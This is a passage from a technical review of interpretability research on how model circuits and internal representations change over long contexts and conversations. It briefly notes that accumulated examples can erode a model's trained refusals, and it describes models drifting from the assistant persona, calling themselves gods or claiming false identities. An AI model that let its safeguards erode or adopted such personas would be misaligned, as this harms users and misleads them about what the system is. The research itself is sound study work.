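If the size of the new window fixes s, the model uses the same rotations for a prompt of 20 tokens as for one of 100,000. A circuit found on short prompts in the extended model then already operates under the altered rotations. The risk is in assuming, without retesting, that a circuit found in the original model still operates in the extended one. LongRoPE, a related method, can change the computation with prompt length because it has a separate set of scaling factors for short contexts, also found by search.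 These methods are common. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* lists YaRN for DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, and a combination of LongRoPE and YaRN for MiniCPM-4.

### Parts of a model that short prompts never use

In a sliding-window layer, each token can attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model family with a window of 128 tokens, and the first two layers of its smaller version, Flash, use only sliding-window attention. On the IOI sentence, a duplicate-token head in one of those layers could attend from the second "John" to the first. If the first "John" were 20,000 tokens back, the head couldn't attend to it. A later layer with longer reach would have to detect the repetition instead.

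Selective sparse attention lets a model look further back but limits how many tokens it reads. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) adds a small component called an indexer, which works before the main attention heads:

1. The indexer gives every earlier token s a relevance score for the current token t, I(t,s) = Σⱼ wⱼ · ReLU(qⱼ · kₛ), where the sum runs over its own few heads and ReLU replaces negative values with zero.
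2. The model keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores.
3. The main attention heads read only those tokens.

When a prompt has at most 2,048 tokens, the indexer excludes none of them. Its choices can't affect the output, so a circuit search on short prompts gives no reason to include it in the circuit. When the context has 50,000 tokens, the indexer excludes about 96% of them. If it excludes the line that contains a file path, a retrieval head can't copy the path, even if the head works exactly as it did on the short prompt.

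This might happen when a token matters to only one retrieval head, because DeepSeek trained the indexer to match the main heads' attention summed over all of them. Such a token contributes little to the sum, so it may rank lower than its importance to the circuit warrants. These losses don't appear to be common enough to hurt overall performance. DeepSeek found no substantial decline from the previous model, which had full attention, and an experimental release with the indexer scored four points higher on one independent long-context test. But DeepSeek also trained all the model's parameters on nearly a trillion tokens after adding the selection step, so similar scores don't establish that the circuits stayed the same.

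DeepSeek-V4 merges tokens before the heads read them. Its layers alternate between two designs. One merges the keys and values of every 4 tokens into a single entry and then selects the best entries, while the other merges every 128 tokens and keeps all the entries. Both also read the latest 128 tokens unmerged.

| Part of the model | On a shorter prompt | On a longer prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding window, V4 | Covers everything up to 128 tokens | Excludes older tokens |
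| Heavy merging, V4 | No merged entries before the first 128 tokens are complete | One entry for every 128 tokens |
| Selection, V4-Flash | Keeps everything up to about 2,048 tokens | Keeps 512 merged entries |
| Selection, V4-Pro | Keeps everything up to about 4,096 tokens | Keeps 1,024 merged entries |
| Selection, V3.2 | Keeps everything up to 2,048 tokens | Keeps 2,048 tokens |

On a 15-token prompt, the V4 layers that merge 128 tokens into each entry can attend only to the sliding window. At 50,000 tokens, they can also attend to about 390 merged entries. The usual test for a retrieval head also stops working, because beyond the last 128 tokens a head can attend only to merged entries, not to the exact token it copies. Copying a file path exactly presumably relies on the layers that merge 4 tokens at a time, because an entry that blends 128 tokens is unlikely to preserve each one.

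However, rotation may affect V4 less, because V4 applies RoPE to only 64 of each head's 512 dimensions. The other 448 can match content the same way at any distance. Barbero and colleagues earlier tried a milder version of this idea, removing rotation from the slowest quarter of the frequencies in a 2-billion-parameter model. The model predicted text slightly better, though they tested it only with a window of 8,000 tokens.

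When a circuit fails in a model with a selector, a researcher can force the selector to keep the relevant tokens and run the prompt again. If the behaviour returns, the heads found on the short prompt still work, and the circuit failed because the selector had dropped tokens they needed. If it doesn't return, the problem is in the heads or in what they read.

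## How fact lookup changes as a list grows

A fact's place among similar facts can matter even in a short prompt. In the box task that Rai and colleagues studied, a circuit for finding the first object in a list did badly at finding the eighth. Studies of longer lists suggest why. They also directly test whether a mechanism found on short prompts still explains a model's answers on longer ones.

The task is entity binding, or linking each item to its facts. Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", a model has to link Ann to pie before it can answer "Who loves pie?" An agent does the same when it tracks which value belongs to which setting.

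### Lookup by place in the list

Research on lists of two or three pairs produced a widely accepted account:

1. The model marks the tokens of each pair with the pair's place in the list, such as "second".
2. When the question mentions "pie", the model retrieves the mark "second" and passes it to the final token.
3. Attention heads at the final token find the name marked "second" and copy it, which gives "Ann".

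Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found such marks in a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Each prompt named two people and said which country's capital each lived in. Swapping the marks on the two countries made the model answer with the other person's city, and accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Changing the encoded token positions had little effect, so the marks identify the pair rather than its distance from the question.

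In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) used stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink. They copied the final token's activations from one story into another with different drinks. When they copied at layers 34 to 52 in Llama-3-70B, the model named the drink in the second story whose position matched that of the first story's answer. That drink wasn't the correct answer to either story's question, so the activations must have carried a position rather than a drink. When they copied after layer 56, the model gave the first story's answer.

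The account fits seven pairs less well. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B that passes along the queried box's position in the list. The circuit alone matched the full model's accuracy of 66%. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) found a direction in activation space that encodes this position. Moving a box's activation along that direction moved the answer down the list, but not always by one item per step. In one example, the answer was "map" for two successive steps, then skipped "coat" and became "string" on the next.

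### One patch, three predictions

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) point out that position alone predicted the models' behaviour poorly in both studies of seven pairs. They call lookup by position the positional mechanism and propose two others. The lexical mechanism uses the item named in the question to search for the group that contains it. The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer to search for the token it points to.

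The pointer is useful because tokens can't attend to later ones. In "Tim loves tea", "Tim" comes before "tea", so the representation at "Tim" can't include what he loves. The model therefore can't answer "Who loves tea?" by searching for a name marked with "tea". Instead, the "tea" in the list stores a pointer to "Tim", the "tea" in the question retrieves that pointer, and the final token uses it to find "Tim". On questions of this kind, blocking the question's item from attending to its earlier mention cut accuracy to 6%. On questions where the lexical mechanism could work, accuracy stayed at 90% even when the question's item was blocked from attending to any listed item. A question whose answer comes first in its group thus needs an extra retrieval step, which a long context could also weaken.

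On an ordinary prompt all three mechanisms give the same answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues separate them with two prompts:

- **Original:** Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- **Alternative:** Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

They patch the final token's residual stream from the alternative prompt into the original, at the last layer before the model retrieves its answer.

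| Signal that controls the answer | What the patch carries | Answer on the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "Second in the list" | jam |
| Lexical | "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | pie |
| None (the patch has no effect) | – | tea |

The answer "pie" is ambiguous, because the patch might have carried the answer itself instead of a pointer to it. To check, they changed the alternative prompt's answer to one that doesn't appear in the original prompt, such as "cod". The model then stopped giving the alternative's answer, but it did give it when they patched one layer later. So the earlier patch must have carried a pointer, which failed because the original prompt had no "cod" to point to.

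### Results with 20 groups

The experiments covered nine models from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families, with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. The ten tasks ranged from sports events to Python dictionaries. All nine models did two of the tasks, and Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B did all ten.

With 20 groups in the list, the positional mechanism controlled the answer when the patch pointed to the first or last group. When the patch pointed to a middle group, that mechanism accounted for only about 20% of Gemma-2-2B's answers. The lexical mechanism had more influence when the answer was the last item in its group, and the reflexive mechanism had more when it was the first. The pattern was similar in the other models and tasks, although in the Qwen family the positional mechanism grew stronger with model size. Mixing 12 phrasings of the facts made little difference.

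The 20% was measured with a patch that forces the signals to disagree, so it doesn't show how accurate the model is on normal prompts, where they agree. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional signal agree with one of the others, Gemma-2-2B consistently chose the item both indicated. The 20% also understates the influence of position, because many answers matched none of the three predictions but came from groups close to the one the positional signal indicated. This means the positional signal is still present in the middle of the list, but imprecise.

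To describe the mixture, they give the answer in group i a score:

Yᵢ = w_P · N(i; p, σ(p)²) + w_L(l) · [i = l] + w_R(r) · [i = r]

Here p, l and r are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to. N is a bell curve centred on p, and each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The width σ depends on p, so the curve can be wide in the middle of the list and narrow at the ends. The weights were fitted on 70% of the 8,000 combinations of p, l and r. The similarity score compares the formula's predictions with the model's output probabilities on held-out combinations, and is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap.

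The table averages their results on the music task over questions about the first, second and third item in a group.

| Version of the formula | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms, blurred place | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| All three mechanisms, exact place | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Blurred place only | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Lexical and reflexive only | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Uniform guess | 0.50 | 0.56 |
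| Older account: always the exact place | 0.44 | 0.55 |

The older account scores below a uniform guess because it puts all its probability on the answer at one exact position, and it scores 0 whenever the model gives that answer no probability. This certainty about position is its main error, since an account that spreads probability over nearby positions does fairly well even without the other two mechanisms.

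The mechanism found on short prompts still operates in a list of 20, but it was incomplete. Short prompts could hardly have revealed this, because a list of two pairs has no middle for the signal to blur in. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested every list length from 3 to 20, the positional mechanism weakened in the middle as the list grew. A circuit found only on questions about the first object would mostly capture lookup by position, which may be why Rai and colleagues' circuit did badly on questions about the eighth.

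These results are evidence about the algorithm more than the components, because the patches replaced the whole residual stream at the final token. They don't show which heads carry each signal, or whether the 72 heads found with seven boxes would be enough for 20 boxes.

### More items or more text

A list of 20 groups also contains more text than a list of three. To separate the effect of text length from that of the number of groups, Gur-Arieh and colleagues added filler sentences to the shorter lists until they were as long as the 20-group list. The padded lists gave nearly the same results as the unpadded ones, so the number of groups mattered much more than the number of tokens. But this control only covers short lengths, because 20 such groups probably take up at most a few hundred tokens.

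A second experiment, on the boxes task in Gemma-2-2B, lengthened the prompt much further by adding filler such as "this is a known fact" between the groups, up to 500 tokens at a time. The mixture of mechanisms stayed much the same over a roughly tenfold increase in tokens. As the filler grew, the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional mechanism controlled slightly more of the answers overall. But by 10,000 tokens, the positional signal had nearly vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first group, and remained stronger in the second half.

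The model's design may account for part of that loss. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) lists Gemma 2 as having a sliding window of 4,096 tokens in half of its layers. At about 500 tokens per group, those layers can attend back only about eight groups from the question. The longest prompts also exceeded the 8,192-token context that Google designed Gemma 2 for. A larger model with a longer window might keep the signal in longer prompts.

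The filler was also unusually easy to ignore because, unlike tool output, it contained nothing to bind. If the number of items matters most, 10,000 tokens of test logs could change the lookup more than 10,000 tokens of bland filler.

Even unrelated text can hurt accuracy much sooner in small models. In *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave eight open models a list of eight pairs, with unrelated filler text between the list and the question. Adding 256 tokens of filler cut median recall from 0.54 to 0.20. Across 12 models, the same filler lowered recall of a single pair by a median of 0.137. A single pair can't be confused with pairs at other positions, so imprecise information about position can't explain that loss.

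This is consistent with the padding experiment, which measured which signal the model follows when the signals conflict. All three signals could weaken together without changing the mixture, and the model would still give more wrong answers.

### Why the middle of a list may be weak

Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that these changes might explain the "lost in the middle" effect. As the context grows, the lexical signal weakens relative to the positional signal, which is already imprecise in the middle, so the lexical signal does less to correct that imprecision.

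The evidence for this is incomplete. In their longest prompts, the weak region covered most of the first half of the list, not just the middle. They also didn't test whether the blur predicts mistakes on unpatched prompts. Ravulapalli and Chadha come closer to testing this, since they found that an item's place in the list helped predict which questions their models got wrong. Predictions from place alone scored between 0.593 and 0.843 in seven models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But their models did best on early items and didn't recover at the end of the list, possibly because the filler separated the last items from the question.

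*Lost in the Middle* offers a competing explanation based on training demands, in which no information is actually lost. In its experiments, training on long-term recall favoured early items, training weighted towards recent items favoured late ones, and training on both produced the familiar dip in the middle. The two explanations may be compatible, because training could teach a model to mark the ends of a list more sharply. The loss also seems to affect information about an item's position more than its content. As the list grew, a classifier became less able to tell middle groups apart by position, but the lexical and reflexive mechanisms could still find the items in those groups.

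### Models that rely less on place

All nine models in the original experiments apply RoPE in every layer. Enouen and Galhotra ran the same kind of patching test on 22 models, including nine that vary or remove the position encoding in some layers. Among answers that matched one of the three mechanisms, the positional mechanism accounted for 65% in Qwen2.5-72B but only 22% in Gemma-4 2B. The positional mechanism was the most common in all 13 models with uniform RoPE and in none of the other nine.

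These models differ in many other ways, so the study also compared 665-million-parameter models trained identically except for their attention design. Adding sliding windows to half the layers did not reduce the models' reliance on position. Also removing RoPE from the other layers roughly halved the ratio of positional answers to lexical and reflexive ones, from 0.30 to 0.14. Training data may matter too. In *Seeing to Generalize* (2026), a model trained only on text relied on position, while one also trained on images relied mainly on content.

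In long contexts, the design without RoPE in its full-attention layers did better at finding several relevant items and answering questions about documents, but worse at distinguishing between similar keys. An agent choosing between several versions of a file has to make that kind of distinction. A lookup circuit found in one model family may therefore be a poor guide to how another family will fail.

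### Richer text and facts that change

Lookup by place extends beyond simple lists. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, used passages that gave several facts about each person or object, such as where someone was born and where they live now. Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B represented these facts in a grid, with one direction for the entity and another for the type of fact. Shifting the activations along either direction moved the answer towards the neighbouring cell. However, the passages were short and generated.

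In longer descriptions, the first item again has an advantage. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B four-sentence descriptions of eight characters and trained a classifier to read each character's trait from later tokens. The classifier could easily read a trait during the next character's description but less well after that, except for the first character's trait, which stayed readable deep into the passage. When a user and an assistant took turns describing characters, the user's descriptions appeared to persist longer. This fading may not impair direct lookup, because the model answered questions about a character by attending to that character's original description.

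The facts in all these experiments stay fixed, but an agent edits files and changes settings as it works. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied prompts in which objects are added, removed and moved. The models combined the relevant operations at the last token, once the question was clear, instead of keeping a running record of where each object was. They also handled removal with a general suppression signal that caused predictable errors. If agents work the same way, researchers may not find the current state of a file in the model's activations until the model needs it.

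## How accumulated examples and dialogue change what a model represents

In the lookup experiments, words keep their ordinary meanings and the model only has to find the right one. But a long context can also teach a model a new task, give familiar words new meanings, or lead the model to treat a claim as true that it would normally reject. A circuit's heads might then perform the same operations as on a short prompt, but on vectors that represent different things.

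### From a few examples to hundreds

In-context learning is easiest to see when a prompt consists of worked examples, such as "hot → cold, tall → short, early →". The model infers the task and answers "late", with no change to its weights. Studies of the attention heads involved usually give the model ten examples or fewer, but current context windows can hold thousands.

More examples help much more on some tasks than on others. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, found that on many datasets with many possible labels, performance kept rising with thousands of examples. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (2024) reports steady gains in classification as the context grew from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens, but less predictable results in science and symbolic reasoning. Accuracy can also fall, as in *AdapShot* (2026), where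 Llama-3.1-8B scored 76% on the question set OpenBookQA with 256 examples and 73% with 512.

Bertsch and colleagues also found that the gains don't come from encoding many examples together. A model with 1,000 examples may therefore process each one much as it would in a short prompt, but have more of them to draw on when it answers. If so, circuits found with ten examples have a good chance of still operating with hundreds.

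### Which heads carry the task

Researchers can extract a compact representation of a task, called a function vector, from a few attention heads. Adding this vector to the residual stream can make the model do the task on a prompt with no examples. In GPT-J, according to *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), the heads with the largest effect attend mostly to the answers in the examples. Induction heads, which complete repeated patterns, attend in a similar way, but several of the function vector heads show no induction pattern on repeated random tokens.

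Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored how much each head contributes to a function vector in three steps:

1. They average the head's output over prompts that each contain ten correct examples of a task.
2. They shuffle the answers in those prompts, so the examples no longer show the task.
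3. They run the model on a shuffled prompt but substitute the average for the head's output. The score is how much this raises the model's output for the right answer.

The top 2% of heads by this score hardly overlapped with the top 2% of induction heads. Seven models had no head in both groups, and the overlap in the other five was 5% to 15%. But function-vector heads also tend to have fairly high induction scores, so removing many induction heads removes some function-vector heads. To control for this, Yin and Steinhardt spared the top function-vector heads when removing induction heads, and vice versa. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads then hurt accuracy on ten-example prompts about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still hurt it substantially.

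In models above 345 million parameters, induction heads mattered more for a different measure, which is how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. The gap narrowed as the models got larger.

The balance between function-vector heads and induction heads may also shift within a single context. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) tested a standard model, one that gained layers during training, and one that runs some of its layers more than once. After the first few tokens, removing function-vector heads initially damaged the model's predictions more than removing induction heads. That damage then levelled off, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing with position and eventually became larger in two of the three models. In those two models, the ranking of the heads therefore depends on which tokens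 are studied. These results concern position in a text rather than the number of examples. On prompts made of examples, function-vector heads mattered more in all three models.

Studies that vary the number of examples mostly cover a small range. *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* (2026) tested 4 to 10 examples in Llama-2-7B and found consistent heads for each task. The function vectors for neighbouring counts also became nearly parallel, so the task representation was settling on a fixed direction.

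Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, found that a function vector v is roughly a weighted sum of contributions from the individual examples:

v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here vᵢ is the function vector the model produces when the final token can attend only to example i and the question. For 3, 5 and 10 examples, the sum had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the real vector, and a preliminary check with 20 examples on two tasks gave similar results. An example's weight depends on the rest of the prompt. With ordinary examples, the heads attend more to the most recent ones, but this bias is weaker by ten examples because each example's representation includes information from those before it. When two-thirds of the examples fit more than one task, the heads attend more to the unambiguous ones.

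Extra examples can also strengthen a task signal. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads whose output describes the task. On antonym prompts, the output of these heads translates into words such as "opposite". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an average of 73% of these heads were the same whether the prompt gave examples or an instruction. More examples activated more of the heads and made their output larger. In 14 of 17 tasks, accuracy rose with the number of active heads, the size of their output, or both.

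Yang and colleagues tested whether the heads' strength affects the answer by taking prompts the model got wrong and replacing the heads' output with a scaled-up average from prompts it got right. This fixed some of the failures. Some of the remaining failures may have come from competing tasks, since ambiguous examples can also activate the heads for a related task. An agent's context could contain many competing cues.

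### What examples do to a head's output

Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, derived an exact formula for what examples do to an attention head's output:

u = w·u′ + b

Here u is the head's output, and u′ is what the output would be if the head attended only to tokens outside the examples. Those tokens actually receive a share w of its attention, and b is what the head reads from the examples.

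Suppose eight examples take 10% of a head's attention, so w is 0.9. If each further example gets the same attention weight, before normalization, as each of the first eight, 256 examples take 78% and w falls to 0.22. Attention dilution shrinks the contribution from the question and the rest of the prompt to about a quarter of its earlier size.

The formula applies to any stretch of context, such as a list of examples or an agent's first 50 turns. But it describes only one layer at a time. The vectors that make up u′ may already contain information that earlier layers copied from the examples, so the examples can affect a head even when w is close to 1.

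Xiong and colleagues averaged w and b over several inputs and applied them to prompts without examples. Across four models and eight tasks, this recovered much of the benefit of the examples. Only a few combinations of layer and token position mattered, and they differed from task to task. The method also worked with many examples when the researchers processed them in separate small batches and averaged the results. That fits Bertsch and colleagues' finding that the model doesn't need to encode all the examples together.

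Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, found that the general category of a task stays readable throughout the context, but vectors that can transfer the task to another run appear only sporadically and may cover just one subtask. A researcher who looks for a task representation at an arbitrary point in a long context may therefore miss it. If an agent's task vector is missing at turn 30, the model may not need it at that token.

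### Gradual evidence and sudden shifts

Behaviour can change abruptly as examples accumulate. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, explain this by treating each example as evidence. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether various statements were things it would say, after showing it up to 128 earlier answers that fitted a particular persona, such as a moral nihilist. They also steered the model by adding a vector for the persona to its activations. Their formula for the odds that the next answer fits the persona is

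log-odds = b + γ·N^(1 − α) + a·m

where N is the number of examples and b is the model's initial leaning, which is negative for an unlikely persona. The strength of the evidence is γ, and α makes later examples count for less than earlier ones. The last term is the effect of steering with strength m. The probability of a matching answer is 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)).

The table uses made-up values, b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, to show what the formula implies.

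| Examples | Log-odds, no steering | Probability, no steering | Probability if steering adds 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −4 | 2% | 12% |
| 16 | −2 | 12% | 50% |
| 36 | 0 | 50% | 88% |
| 64 | 2 | 88% | 98% |
| 100 | 4 | 98% | 99.8% |

The log-odds rise smoothly, but most of the change in behaviour happens between 16 and 64 examples. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the point at which the persona becomes more likely than not:

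N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1 − α))

With these values, N* is 36 without steering and 16 with it. In the real data, the formula's predicted crossover points correlated with the measured ones at 0.97, and its predicted probabilities correlated with the model's at 0.98.

Sun's work on addition suggested that a sudden change in accuracy may mark a switch to another circuit. But under Bigelow and colleagues' formula, a single mechanism that slowly gathers evidence can produce an equally sudden change. Measuring log-odds instead of accuracy would help distinguish these explanations, since a switch between circuits should also make the log-odds jump or bend.

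The high correlations don't show that the formula can predict behaviour in long contexts from short ones. Bigelow and colleagues held out steering strengths, not context lengths, so the fit used data from the full range of examples. The formula also applies only to average behaviour when there are two alternatives, but an agent usually has many possible next actions. Accumulated examples can erode behaviour that developers trained into a model, including its refusal of harmful requests.

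### When familiar words take on new meanings

Examples can also change how a model represents the words in them. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" at random on a grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B the list of words visited by a random walk between neighbouring squares. The prompt never mentions a grid, but the model can infer from the list which words may follow each other.

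To see whether the model's internal vectors came to reflect the grid, they averaged each word's activations over the latest 50 tokens and calculated the Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average vector for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar vectors. As the list of words grew, the energy fell and the vectors rearranged into a rough copy of the grid. The energy reached its lowest point shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly. Copying word pairs that had already appeared couldn't explain how accuracy rose.

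The reorganisation happens across the model's layers as well as over the length of the context. In a similar experiment with words arranged in a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as their usual meanings suggest. By layer 26 they were on opposite sides, matching their positions in the ring. A circuit that reads these words in an early layer would therefore receive different information from one that reads them in a later layer.

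New meanings don't always displace the old ones. When Park and colleagues shuffled the days of the week around a ring, the two main directions of variation in the model's representations still showed the normal order from Monday to Sunday. The shuffled order appeared in the next two directions, and the model learned to follow it. A component that reads only the main directions could behave as it did before the shuffle.

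A model also can't necessarily use a map it has rearranged. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, reproduced the effect in three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B. They put the walk either in a user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. The models reliably continued the walk when it was in their own reply but struggled when it was in the user's message, even though the internal map was about as good in both cases. The two prompts contained the same walk and differed in whose message it was in and in a few formatting tokens before the answer. Longer walks didn't solve the problem.

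Lepori and colleagues also asked the models to infer a rule from examples, such as "move two squares down". At best, on a grid of 16 words, the models were right about 40% of the time. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some scored above 75%, so these models could learn the rule but had trouble applying it to a map they had inferred. A researcher who finds an orderly map of a codebase in an agent's activations would still have to show that the agent's actions depend on it.

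### A factuality direction that reverses

Conversations can change representations much faster than lists of examples do. Researchers can often find a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such a direction still separates them as a conversation develops, mainly using Gemma 3 27B.

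They wrote yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and gave the model each one with both possible answers. They recorded the residual stream at the "Yes" or "No" and trained a simple linear classifier to tell factual answers from non-factual ones. They then measured how well the classifier separated the answers to new questions:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

where φ is the classifier's score for an answer to question q, a⁺ is the factual answer and a⁻ is the non-factual one. If the factual answer scores 3 and the other scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores are the other way round, it subtracts 5. A negative margin means that the direction now labels answers backwards.

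Such a direction might reflect which answer the model expects to give rather than which one is factual. To check this, Lampinen and colleagues used a prompt of only about 75 words, in which they told the model that it was opposite day and added two questions with false answers. The margin shrank sharply after the instruction and became negative over the next two exchanges. A direction for ethical answers also flipped.

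They therefore refitted the factuality direction on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, so that it had to identify the factual answer even when the prompt called for a false one. The main experiments used this stricter version.

Next, they inserted two conversations into the context as if Gemma had taken part in them. In one, the model talks about its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. As each conversation progressed, the margin became negative for questions on its topic but stayed roughly the same for generic questions. One of the questions about consciousness was "Do you experience qualia?", and the researchers counted "no" as the factual answer.

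The model's own answers changed in much the same way.

| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | After opposite-day prompt | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| What the model is | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

Lampinen and colleagues class questions such as "Are you a large language model?" as generic, but accuracy on them fell by more than a quarter after the chakras conversation. This makes sense if the model was playing a role, because a conversation in which it calls itself a god is also relevant to questions about what it is.

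The reversal appeared in nearly all layers where the classifier could reliably identify factual answers, starting about a third of the way through the model. It also appeared when the researchers held the conversation about consciousness with Gemma itself instead of replaying one. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 reversed somewhat less, and the 4-billion-parameter version changed little, perhaps because it makes less use of context.

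There is less evidence from other model families. Qwen3-14B's factuality and ethics directions flipped on opposite day. But without any conversation, the model answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so Lampinen and colleagues couldn't test whether a conversation reversed its answers.

### Why length doesn't explain the reversal

The reversals came within a few turns, when the context was still much shorter than a typical agent's. The researchers also asked the generic and topical questions at the same point in the same conversation, so length and position were the same for both, but only the topical ones reversed.

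In another test, two copies of a language model argued about whether they were conscious. After a few turns, the factuality margin swung back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. The context only got longer, so length can't explain these swings.

Stories had much less effect than conversations. A science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, written in response to a request for ten pages, hardly changed the model's representations. A story about a language model becoming conscious shifted them somewhat more, but still much less than the conversation on the same subject. The effect therefore depends on both the subject and whether the model is a participant or the author of something clearly fictional.

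A change of role can also undo some of the shift. The researchers added an exchange to the end of the chakras conversation in which the user asks the model to review its responses and the model criticises them. The margin for the chakras questions moved back towards the correct answers but remained negative. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) describes a similar carry-over from earlier turns, in which the model's representation rotates only part of the way when its behaviour changes.

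Lampinen and colleagues interpret these results as role-play, meaning that the representations reflect the part the model is playing at that moment rather than a lasting change in what it knows. The swings during the argument support this interpretation, and so does the finding that a script from another source has much the same effect as a conversation the model took part in.

Their evidence has several limits. They tested only a few conversations, because each one needed its own set of questions, and they didn't identify the mechanism behind the change. They recorded the activations after the answer had appeared in the prompt, so the probe results don't show that the factuality direction causes the model to choose an answer. Asking a question might also change the role the model is playing.

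Some directions become more consistent during a conversation. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) fitted a separate direction for agreement at each turn of a discussion between models, and found that the directions became more alike as the discussion went on. Researchers therefore have to test each direction separately. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that even a plain instruction to judge whether statements are true shifts the directions that separate true statements from false ones.

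### Steering at different points in a conversation

Steering tests more directly whether a direction still has the same effect. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a new direction that predicted, at the token just before the answer, whether the model should say "Yes". With no conversation in the context, adding this direction made the model say "Yes" more often, as expected. After the chakras conversation, adding it made the model say "Yes" to chakra questions less often. After the consciousness conversation, it still had roughly its usual effect on the consciousness questions.

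The chakras result is hard to reconcile with Bigelow and colleagues' formula, in which steering shifts the log-odds by the same amount, a·m, in every context. The formula would fit only if a changed sign. Their experiments used a series of consistent answers in one format, and steering may be more predictable there than in an open conversation. Even there, steering had no clear effect on some models.

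Steering can also become less effective over many turns because the model's replies become less fluent. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) steered Qwen3-8B towards a concept during 20-turn conversations and counted the replies that were both fluent and on the concept. With a standard method, which adds the average difference between two sets of activations, the proportion fell from 36% to 10% because the model got stuck repeating itself. With the paper's own method, it fell from 93% to 80%. Replies were on the concept slightly more often by the end, so the decline came from a loss of fluency. A researcher who saw only the combined score might wrongly conclude that the direction no longer represented the concept.

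### Drift away from the assistant persona

A conversation can also change the character a model plays. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer questions as themselves and as characters from a list of 275, including a jester, a ghost and a lawyer. They averaged the activations for each character, then subtracted the average over all the characters from the average for the model answering as itself. They call the resulting direction the assistant axis.

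When the researchers steered models away from the assistant end of this direction, the models became more willing to take on other identities. For example, Qwen, when told to act as an economist, said it was born in São Paulo.

Other AI models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four kinds of topic. All three models stayed close to their usual persona when helping with code or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. All the conversations had the same 15-turn limit, so the subject made more difference than the length.

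The latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends more on what the user has just said than on where the model was before. But the data combined all four topics, so some of this predictive power may come from the messages revealing the topic, such as therapy or coding. Users also respond to what came before, so earlier turns can affect the model through the user's next message.

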